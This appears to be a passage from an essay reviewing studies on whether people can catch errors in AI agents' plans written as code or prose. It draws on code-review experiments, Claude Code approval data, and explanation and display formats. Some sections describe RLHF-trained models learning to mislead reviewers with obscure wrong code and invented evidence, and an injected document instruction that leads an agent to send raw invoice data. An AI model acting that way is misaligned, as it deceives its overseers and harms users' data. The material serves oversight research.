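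Existing tests mostly favour programs, but they compare them with weak alternatives. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart: a decision tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five situations. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable and interpretable. This result is unsurprising. After seeing the full network, participants consistently said that they would have given up if the researchers had used it instead of the simplified one. These findings do not show that a program is easier to judge than a paragraph of prose.

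*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that turns a trained network into a Python program of nested "if" statements. Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated four policies for the video game Pong, and they rated the Python program highest on every measure, including how well they could follow it and how much they trusted it. But the other three policies were a set of long polynomial equations, a list of rules full of numerical thresholds and a policy in formal logic, so the study did not compare code with prose. The ratings were also impressions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and participants were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully. Such ratings are weak evidence of how many flaws a reader would catch, since Siu's participants preferred the English text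 but did not judge it any more accurately.

The better evidence for code in that paper is that the researchers could improve the programs by editing them. Their Pong program contains the test `if Enemy.y <= 0.25`, so it sometimes decides where to move based on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. This usually works because the two are almost always at the same height, but it fails against an opponent who stops moving after returning the ball. After the researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`, the program played well against both kinds of opponent. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they added a single instruction to surface when carrying a diver, and the share of games in which the program rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

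Code has a real advantage here, because nobody could have made such a precise repair to a neural network by hand, and a prose description such as "moves the paddle to meet the ball" would have left out the Pong flaw. However, the researchers were experts who already knew from earlier work that Pong policies tend to follow the opponent. The experiment did not ask the 19 practitioners to find the flaw, so it is unclear how many would have noticed it unprompted. The names in the program also need some explanation, because `LEFT` in this version of Pong moves the paddle down.

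### Measuring legibility without people

Because human studies are expensive, Bashir and colleagues use GPT-4 as a substitute in a measure called LINT. GPT-4 explains a program in plain language, without programming jargon or a line-by-line account. A separate copy of GPT-4 then tries to rebuild the program from the explanation, and the score is how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original. On ten short C programs, the score was perfect for clear versions and zero for versions that programmers had deliberately made unreadable. They also padded 20 game-playing policies with lines that had no effect. The rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals 94.5% of the time without padding, 86.6% with some and 73.2% with more.

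This shows that useless code makes a program harder for a model to follow, and it probably does the same for people. But LINT measures what GPT-4 can follow, and the researchers assumed without testing that the padded programs were harder for people. They still regard user studies as the gold standard. A policy can also score high even when the rebuilt program loses a detail. In one example, the original policy used a loop inside another loop to give top priority to training workers. The rebuilt program lost that structure, and behaved the same only because there was nothing else to spend resources on early in the game.

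In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared about 40,000 small policies without using human or artificial readers. They wrote each policy as simple step-by-step Python so that they could compare different kinds fairly. They used the time a computer needs to choose one action to estimate the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. Decision trees were faster than neural networks, but a small network's program could be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters, because a tree can have many branches even though each decision follows only one path through them.

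Neither number measures human understanding well. Single-letter variable names, for instance, would improve a program's score for size. But the distinction behind the two measurements is useful to anyone reviewing a script. A reader can find out what the file-deletion script will do to one contract by following that contract through a few lines. Before approving the script, however, they need to know that it will never delete a held file, which means considering every file and every way a lookup could fail.

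## Do programmers notice what is wrong in long or dense code?

Someone who writes Python every day can read the file-deletion script without help, but may still approve it. The objection that code plans can be long and dense applies even to readers like this. Programmers have reviewed one another's code for decades, so researchers have been able to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes.

### Why reading code takes effort

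A person reading a program has to keep in their head the intermediate values that a computer would store when running it. To judge whether line 14 of the file-deletion script should delete a given file, a reader must remember the cut-off from line 3 and which files lines 10 to 13 have already skipped. They must also follow the call on line 12 up to `on_hold`, then the call on line 6 to `get_hold`, which is in another file. And they must imagine inputs that the code doesn't mention, such as a file with no owner or a register that is offline.

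*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers with more working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind during a task) were better at finding faults that show only when a reader combines code from several places. Working memory made much less difference for other faults. The flaw in lines 7 and 8 is of the first kind, because a reader can see it only by combining those lines with lines 12 to 14.

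### How many faults reviewers find

Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 106 people, about two-thirds of them software developers, reviewed a change consisting of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long. The researchers planted two bugs in the files and did not mention them to the reviewers. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 were meant to get a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. In the other bug, a missing `break` made the program apply the UK shipping rate and then double it.

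Of the participants, 52 (49%) caught the discount bug and 50 (47%) caught the shipping bug. Only 26 found both, and 30 found neither. These were common mistakes in short files, and the researchers had excluded anyone who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task. But the participants were new to the code, whereas a colleague reviewing a familiar system would know what it was meant to do.

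The researchers also swapped the order of the files. When the file with the discount bug came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. The difference for the shipping bug was smaller and could easily have been chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet about three-quarters thought the position of the bugs had not affected them. This is a drawback for code plans, because a script often gathers information first and acts on it later, so the steps that can't be undone tend to come near the end.

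What reviewers are looking for seems to matter even more than the order. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people review code that contained security vulnerabilities. Asking them to focus on security raised the probability of detection eightfold. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code, brought no significant further improvement. In an earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), participants who had not found a vulnerability looked at the same change a second time. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises such work as finding that developers often missed a well-known and easily detected vulnerability, but that many more found it once they knew one was there.

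Many of the people who miss a fault can therefore understand it but weren't looking for it. So an overseer who asks of a script "could this ever delete a held file?" should do much better than one who asks whether it looks all right. But the overseer has to think of the question, and the agent's plan may go wrong in a way that nobody has thought to ask about.

### Whether longer changes hide more

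Software teams often advise developers to keep changes small. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) cites research that found review highly effective on smaller changes. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examined Chromium OS, the open-source basis of Google's ChromeOS, and found that reviewers were more likely to miss security defects when a change touched several directories. They were more likely to catch them when the review took longer. The researchers suspect that developers who do many reviews become less careful.

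*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) is the largest recent study. It analysed 330,343 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) that each changed at least two files. Each additional file reduced the odds that any particular file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file's odds of getting a comment are about a quarter as high in a 20-file change as in a 5-file change. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, though, since a reviewer can study a file carefully and have nothing to say about it.

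Rahman and colleagues also tried to measure how many bugs got past review. Among files that a later pull request changed again, they counted a file as buggy if the next change was a bug fix. By this measure, more than 60% of files were buggy in pull requests of two or three files, 35% in those of ten files, and more than 59% in those of over twenty. They suggest that a very small change may not give a reviewer enough context. I would not rely much on this result, but it at least shows that splitting a change into the smallest possible pieces does not guarantee a good review.

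The link between size and later bugs was weak, and the next fix to a file may repair a bug that predates the change. These studies also count files, whereas an agent's script is usually a single file. The evidence that reviewers pay less attention to each part of a longer change is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many faults they miss as a result. All of this evidence applies only when somebody reads the change, and only about one in eight of the 219,476 pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues collected had received any review comment.

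### One dangerous command in a long session

A shell command is a line that tells the operating system what to do, and it can be very dense. `rm -rf ./build` deletes a folder called "build", while `rm -rf ~` deletes the user's entire home folder. Coding agents run many such commands. In its manual mode, Claude Code shows an approval prompt before running most of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people use these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm.

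Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Part of this drop may occur because people who approve without reading get through more prompts, but one would also expect a drop if people gradually stop reading.

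The testers had none of their own work at risk, so these figures probably understate how careful people are with their own files. Anthropic was also justifying a decision to make auto mode the default. It doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands during the experiment, and readers need that false alarm rate to interpret the 89%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of the classifier. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the system should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

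Data from ordinary use support the experiment's result, though less clearly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

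Participants missed about six in seven clearly dangerous commands, which is a poor result even with a generous allowance for the artificial setting. The experiment tested vigilance over many small decisions. In one way this favours code plans, because a script that replaces fifty commands needs one approval instead of fifty. But the dangerous command would then be one line in a long program, and the experiment did not test whether people would notice it there.

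### Why users reject more plans than commands

Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of command prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. The high approval rate for commands doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

These plans are prose, so the 39% is not evidence about how people treat plans written as scripts. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent in plan mode reads files and runs commands to explore, then writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. In the code editor VS Code, the plan opens as a Markdown document (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) that the user can comment on, according to Anthropic's guide to the editor.

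It does suggest that people engage more with a plan than with a command. But users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then telling the agent what to change, so some rejections may mean only that the user prefers a different software library or has thought of something to add. A plan also contains more to object to than a command. If users objected to 3% of decisions, whether in a plan or a command, a plan with 16 independent decisions would draw at least one objection about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if nobody read it more carefully. Plans are also rarer than commands, and many users see them because they chose plan mode, presumably to discuss the work first. Anthropic does not report whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones.

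By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or JavaScript program. Such broad rules defeat the purpose of a code plan, because an agent can write a script and run it before anyone has looked at it. Auto mode ignores these broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier.

### When an AI wrote the code

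Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* that agents tend to make larger changes across more files than people do, and present risky and routine parts with the same confidence. A reviewer can ask a colleague why they did something, but an agent may invent its reasons. The researchers held a workshop where 17 practitioners listed needless complexity and mental load among their problems, but most of the votes for "dangerous" problems went to those concerning trust.

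Distrust could at least make people read more carefully. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them, but people had written all the code. Each passage was labelled for only some participants, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without a label.

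Participants looked longer at code with the label. The difference was about 5 seconds on a six-line passage that took 15 seconds on average, and 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex passage of 25 lines. It was negligible on passages that were quick to read. The label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between points, which the researchers treat as a measure of thoroughness, but many participants said they had been more thorough.

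Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but did not measure who found them, so their experiment can't show whether the extra time produced a more thorough review. They conclude that it did not, which may be too harsh. Staying longer on the same lines could be a sign of harder thinking, and they cite an earlier study in which longer looks at buggy code went with finding more bugs.

One incidental finding was that seven participants treated the prompt in the label as a requirement, going back and forth between it and the code to check that the code did what the prompt had asked for. An overseer who sees the original request beside a plan written as code can make the same comparison without a summary from the model.

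In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the snippets quoted in each question. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

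People who used the agent completed more of the first task, and did so faster, but understood their code much less well. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a large gap by the usual convention. They did not do much better at extending the program, even though they started from better code. They recognised that they understood less, but still preferred the agent.

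This is a warning about approving code without reading it, but only indirect evidence about overseers. The comparison group had written their own code, which no overseer of a code plan does. Half the questions tested people's memory of what their code contained, but an overseer has the script in front of them. The two groups scored about the same on the questions closest to an overseer's task, which asked how the website would behave if a given line changed. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still learn how their program behaves. The students could also run their website, whereas an overseer has to judge a plan before it runs.

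Careful reviewing may have helped. The seven agent users who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who accepted them by sending the next prompt. But the careful reviewers had also done better on a quiz before the task, and even they scored below the average of the people who wrote their own code.

### Models that learn to pass inspection

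Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to produce outputs that people rate highly. A model can earn high ratings by being right or by being wrong in ways that people don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to be wrong in these ways without anyone intending it.

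In a pilot, the people who judged programs mostly wrote two or three simple tests and checked whether the program passed. The researchers imitated this by rewarding a small model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The training barely improved the model's ability to solve the problems, but the share of wrong programs that the students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

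The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that the students wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. In one case, both versions of the model got a problem wrong. The original model put its faulty logic in a short function called `check`, where the students easily found the error. The trained model used nested loops and no functions, so the students relied on tests, and the program passed them all. The training did not directly reward either obscurity or readability.

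The researchers found a similar effect in prose. When models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after one form of training and from 46.7% to 70.2% after another. The trained models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Writing plans in prose therefore does not avoid this problem.

Wen and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards and tested them on competition problems instead of agent plans, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The incentive they identified still matters. When they rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, it solved more problems and misled people far less often when it was wrong. But competition problems come with dozens of tests, and nobody has a ready-made set for a task like "delete the right customer files". The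 researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on their own model, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to check a plan by examining the internals of the model that wrote it.

### Whether agents could write for their reviewers

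Advocates of code plans can reply that agents don't have to write obscure code. The loop in the file-deletion script could look like this:

```python
for file in files_not_modified_since(cutoff):
    hold = hold_status(file)   # "held", "not held" or "unknown"
    if hold in ("not held", "unknown"):
        delete_file(file.id)
        send_email(file.owner, f"We have deleted {file.name}.")
```

If the new helper functions do what their names suggest, this version treats every file exactly as the original does. But the decision to delete files whose hold status is unknown is now explicit on the third line, so a reviewer no longer has to work it out from an error handler several lines away. The reviewer must trust or check two more functions, though.

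Some evidence suggests that such changes help. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which programmers spent less time on code with less nesting. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, agent users understood their programs better when the programs had fewer lines. They also did better when comments made up a smaller proportion of the program, which is more surprising, since programmers usually add comments to help the reader. Some participants said that comments made it easier to see where to add new features. The experiment had only 27 agent users and did not control program length, so these patterns are suggestive at best.

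Better tools could also direct reviewers' attention within code that remains long. Heander and colleagues designed one that starts with an overview, then shows single files and then snippets, and marks the risk of each file and line. Of 43 practitioners who watched a demonstration, 63% expected it to reduce overall review effort, but they had not used the tool to look for faults. A reviewer who reads only the lines marked as risky also depends on whatever assigned the marks.

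Balepur and colleagues propose training agents to write readable code, with a reward based partly on measures such as length. They acknowledge that models could exploit these measures. A model rewarded for short programs could pack several operations into each line, which would probably make the code harder to check. A more direct reward would be the share of planted faults that human reviewers catch in the model's programs, but collecting enough reviews would take skilled reviewers a lot of time.

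## What can an overseer who does not program judge?

The finance manager who asked for the travel emails can't read the script, but replacing it with a prose plan may not solve the problem, because people are not very good at judging prose plans either.

### Prose plans that look fine

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online used an assistant that wrote a plan in numbered English steps and then carried it out in a simulation. The assistant's plans were flawed for three tasks (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a TV repair) and correct for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan). One group could edit each plan before it ran, another could correct each action during the run, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

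Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among the 127 who could not edit the plans, trust averaged 87% for both the correct and the flawed plans.

Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, but the average quality of the plans fell slightly. Edits improved the flawed currency plan a little and made all three correct plans worse. The share of tasks with a correct outcome ranged from 47% to 56% across the four groups, and the differences were not significant.

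The currency task shows why a flawed plan can be hard to spot. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Every run failed when participants could not edit the plan. They had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but the plan still looks complete to an ordinary reader because the problem lay in how the assistant would interpret it. In a script, each transaction would need its own call, and a programmer could see whether both were there.

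For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of runs succeeded when participants could not intervene during execution, against 22% to 23% when they could. The credit card plan, by contrast, was flawed but still produced the right outcome in 78% of the fully automatic runs, so the people who trusted it were not being unreasonable.

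He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people because they were plausible. They were tidy and logical, and covered most of what the user had asked for. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of today's agents. Newer models presumably write fewer flawed plans, but I see no reason to expect the remaining flaws to be easier to spot. The experiment also had no plans written as code, so it provides only a baseline for prose.

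### Accurate explanations of hidden code

An overseer who can't read a code plan will usually get an explanation in English. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested how well people judge a program from an accurate English explanation.

The researchers recruited 10 marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. Each participant assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical TV company. A language model had written and run the code for each one, then explained its methods and results. Participants saw only the explanation, which the researchers had checked against the code and corrected where necessary. Most users can't expect such a check. To encourage scepticism, the researchers warned participants in every task that the AI often makes mistakes, had them restate its methods in their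 own words, and gave the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment.

Participants still did not detect any flaw consistently, and many flaws were found by only one person. Some flaws that Virk and Liu classed as safety-critical, meaning that they would lead directly to a bad decision, were missed by everyone.

Spotting many of these flaws required no statistical knowledge. An analysis of sudden peaks in sales did not account for holidays, and most of the participants did not mention this, even though they worked in marketing and sales. Another analysis, meant to find ways to maximise sales, left out the option of spending more on advertising than the company had spent before, and all of the participants missed this.

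The participants still reported 79 flaws between them, 72% of which involved technical content. But they were better at spotting errors in the explanation than omissions. Some also raised mistaken objections. One manager, for example, wanted to use more data for testing the model than for training it.

An accurate explanation removes the language barrier, but the reader may still lack the knowledge to judge what it says. One explanation gave a "mean squared error" of about 134 million and correctly defined this as the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. Few sales managers could tell from this whether the forecasts were any good. The square root, about 11,600, is roughly the size of a typical error in the same units as sales, so a manager could at least compare it with sales in an ordinary week.

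Omissions are harder to fix. For example, the explanation "the file-deletion script skips files under legal hold" is true when the register works, but a reader would have to think to ask what happens when it doesn't. If the explanation added "if the register is offline, the script deletes the file anyway", a records manager who knows no Python would probably object immediately, perhaps sooner than a programmer reading lines 7 and 8. So a non-programmer can judge an error like this one if the explanation mentions it, but an explanation that covers every such case may be as long as the program.

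### Separate steps and alternatives

In a second survey, with 18 professionals and newly generated analyses, Virk and Liu tried to make the explanations easier to criticise. They broke every explanation into separate steps. For half of each participant's tasks, they also listed two plausible alternatives to the choices the AI had made.

Separating the steps substantially improved detection of only one flaw. The AI had been asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but had tested only $1,000. With separate steps, 8 of 9 participants noticed, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. When the explanation also listed alternatives, only 4 of 9 noticed. The groups were small, and this was the most favourable result among many flaws, so it is weak evidence that formatting helps.

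The alternatives had mixed effects. On four tasks, participants who saw them found the most flaws by a large margin, but on three others they found fewer than participants who saw only the steps. The alternatives were often technical, such as a different statistical model, and some participants could not tell whether they were improvements. The extra flaws people found were not directly related to the alternatives they saw, so perhaps seeing that the AI could have done something else made them more critical in general. If so, this is mildly encouraging for Drexler's idea of having people choose between competing plans, although they would need alternatives they could understand.

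No change to the explanations would have exposed errors that exist only in the code. Virk and Liu left such errors out of their surveys because participants had no way to see them. Their example is a program that calls `RandomForestRegressorFit`, a function that doesn't exist. That mistake would stop the program, so somebody would notice it. Code that runs but doesn't match its explanation is worse. If the travel script counted rejected expenses while its explanation read "approved expenses", the finance manager could not discover the error by studying the explanation.

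### What beginners see in code

Showing people the code is the obvious response. The best evidence on how well this works comes from beginning programmers, and people who do not program at all would presumably do worse.

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 students who had taken one introductory course using Python. The students read an English description of a small function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read a program a model had written for the same problem and predicted its output. They got all three answers right for 59% of the descriptions but only 33% of the programs. Even when they had understood the description, they failed on the program 58% of the time.

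This is one of the few direct comparisons of prose and code, and the students clearly found prose easier. But half of the programs contained bugs, and the students did much worse on those. The descriptions covered only what the function was supposed to do, so a student could understand a description perfectly and still not know what the faulty program would do. Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the same answer for the program as for the description when the program did something else, even though the researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs. Students often seem to have read the code as if it did what the description said.

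More than half of the students encountered Python features they didn't know. One had never seen `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. Zi and colleagues also found that half of the students had at some point recognized that a program was wrong without being able to predict its output. An overseer in that position could still reject the plan, so the 33% probably understates how useful the code would be to them.

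People with more programming skill find more defects in an agent's code, though even skilled programmers miss many. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough, since there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of using AI agents did no better. Using agents every day may make overseers who don't program feel more competent without making them better at finding faults.

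Participants' confidence was not a reliable guide to whether they had missed a defect either. In 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

People who struggle with code tend to look for another explanation of it. Participants in *IntelliExplain* (2024), a study of non-professional programmers, had to invent their own ways of asking a chatbot to explain the code it had written. So for most non-programmers, the practical choice is between different ways of presenting a program rather than between code and prose.

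### Diagrams, checklists and tables

Results conflict on whether diagrams help overseers who do not program. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of summarising what a web-browsing agent had done. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

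People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable, much like the people who trusted the flawed plans in the experiment by He and colleagues. A flowchart shows the process, but an agent can follow a sensible process and still make a mistake in one step. A list of assumptions shows the reader what the agent decided without asking. In an earlier study by the same team, an agent compared aquarium tickets with annual passes for a family. Only two of the twelve participants noticed that it had assumed the family did not live in Washington State, an assumption that affected the price.

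However, the checklist did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy in the team's final test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built it into a full interface and tried it on 12 new people, who judged 77% of the answers correctly, against 73% with the ordinary interface. They found errors faster, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, against 3.6 with the ordinary interface. The researchers had based the checklist on the agent's own account, so it could show a green tick beside a requirement the agent had not met. They suspect that the ticks made people overconfident.

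*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* shows only that a good diagnosis helps people who can't produce one themselves. Ten non-technical professionals looked for the causes of past failures. They scored 18% with the raw record of what the agent had done, 52% with a chatbot's explanation, and 76% with a diagram, a structured explanation and recommended fixes. Software developers scored 42% with the raw record. The 76% can't be credited to the diagram alone, because the structured explanation named the cause of the failure. Each person also saw only one failure in each format.

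What else is on the screen may also matter. *Flowcode* (2026) describes a programming environment for learners, who liked its flowchart of their code. But when a written explanation came with code, they often scrolled past the explanation to the code. The learners wanted to edit their programs, so a manager might behave differently.

Tables are another possibility. Virk and Liu cite earlier work in which visual editors and extra spreadsheet columns showing intermediate results helped people diagnose problems in AI-written code. For the travel script, a spreadsheet could have a row for each employee, with columns for approved, pending and rejected expenses, the total the script uses, the limit and the recipient of any email. A finance manager who saw that the total left out £4,000 of pending claims could decide whether that was right without knowing which line of code left them out.

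### Judging effects and limits instead of programs

Tables like this suggest a more general reply to the objection that many overseers can't read code. Overseers may not need to judge the program, as long as they can judge what it will do and what it must not do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations decide explicitly how people will oversee payments, deletions, permission changes and outside messages, and argues that high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval.

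*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much people benefit from seeing the effects of an action. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a document then leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. When the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, the request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name doesn't indicate what the file contains.

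The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four displays. Each person judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
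| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

In the last display, participants read a consequence statement, for example that the attachment contained data from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The statement did not cover whether this was allowed. Participants could check the statement against the supporting events.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the estimated 7.9-percentage-point reduction relative to the full log had a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People decided a little faster with the statement than with the log (a median of 33 seconds against 39), but took twice as long as with the short description.

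These results are fairly encouraging for overseers who can't program, because none of the displays required anyone to read code. But Hossain and colleagues did not specifically recruit non-programmers, and half of the requests were unsafe, far more than anyone would see in ordinary use. The consequence statements were also always correct. In practice, software would have to work out the consequences, and people can't object to a consequence the software has missed. Even with the best display, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

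Showing people a plan in advance may help even if they don't catch errors. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to correct such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. Participants' comments suggested that they intervened when they recognised that a moment required their judgement.

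Judging the final outcome is easier than judging a plan, but it often comes too late. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that when users can confirm only at the end, one early error can spread through the task and force them to start again. Starting again does not undo the damage if the agent has already sent emails or erased files. Asking users to confirm every step keeps errors from spreading, but it is tedious.

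This gives code plans an advantage even if nobody reads the code, since a manager can judge the list from a dry run before the agent acts. The marketers in the surveys by Virk and Liu also asked for concrete results, such as charts of the forecasts, instead of abstract statistics. A chart of predicted and actual sales might have shown them that a model was missing the holiday peaks, although nobody tested this.

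Still, an outcome can look right when the program is wrong. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the hidden defects passed every check that participants could run. Participants missed most of the defects, even though they knew that the checks covered only basic functions. A preview has the same weakness if it leaves out the case that goes wrong. It can also be too long to read, since a manager who might check a list of 40 emails won't check 40,000 file names.

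Limits can help with both problems, because software can enforce them even if nobody understands the script. A manager could insist that the file-deletion script stop after 500 files, or that it move files to a bin for thirty days instead of erasing them. Choosing these limits takes knowledge of the business rather than of Python. But under the first limit, the script could still delete 400 files that the company is legally required to keep. Under the second, the company could recover those files if someone noticed the mistake within thirty days.

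## How often do reviewers read a summary instead of the code?

Unlike the finance manager, a programmer can read either the script or a summary of it. If programmers usually read the summary instead, a code plan is much less useful.

Measuring how often reviewers read a summary instead of the code would require a record of what they looked at before approving something, such as a log of opened files or eye-tracking data. The reviewers would have to be doing their ordinary work, with both the code and a model-written summary available. A search for such a record from 2025 or 2026 found none. Khojah and colleagues tracked reviewers' eyes but didn't give them a summary. The remaining evidence is indirect or comes from small groups.

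### Watching developers work with an agent

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) has the closest thing to a direct record of what reviewers read. Researchers watched 19 developers at one company work through 33 issues with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. After each run, the agent usually explained its changes in a chat window and showed them in the editor as a diff, which marks the lines that differ from the old version.

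The developers preferred the code to the summary. When the agent changed code, they reviewed the diff 67% of the time and the explanation 31% of the time. They also ranked detailed explanations of changes as the least important of the agent's features.

The paper is less clear about how often developers read the explanation but skipped the diff. Its wording on the overlap is ambiguous, so the figure could be about 8% or about 24%, though the lower one fits the paper's other totals better. After 23% of prompts, the developers reviewed neither and relied on having watched the agent work. If the lower figure is right, they skipped both more often than they read only the explanation.

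These developers knew that researchers were watching them, and most had never used an agent like this before. The researchers worked for the same company as the developers, and it promotes AI products. The developers had also given the agent its instructions and followed most of its work live, so they knew more about each change than a reviewer who had no part in making it.

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) describes four software engineers who asked an agent to write a script to find a particular Excel file and copy data out of it. The agent began with a plan, and three of the four read the conversation and the plan carefully. Their attention dropped once the agent started writing and running code. Two looked around the room while it worked, and a third made the remark quoted in the title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had,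 and only two could summarise what the first function did.

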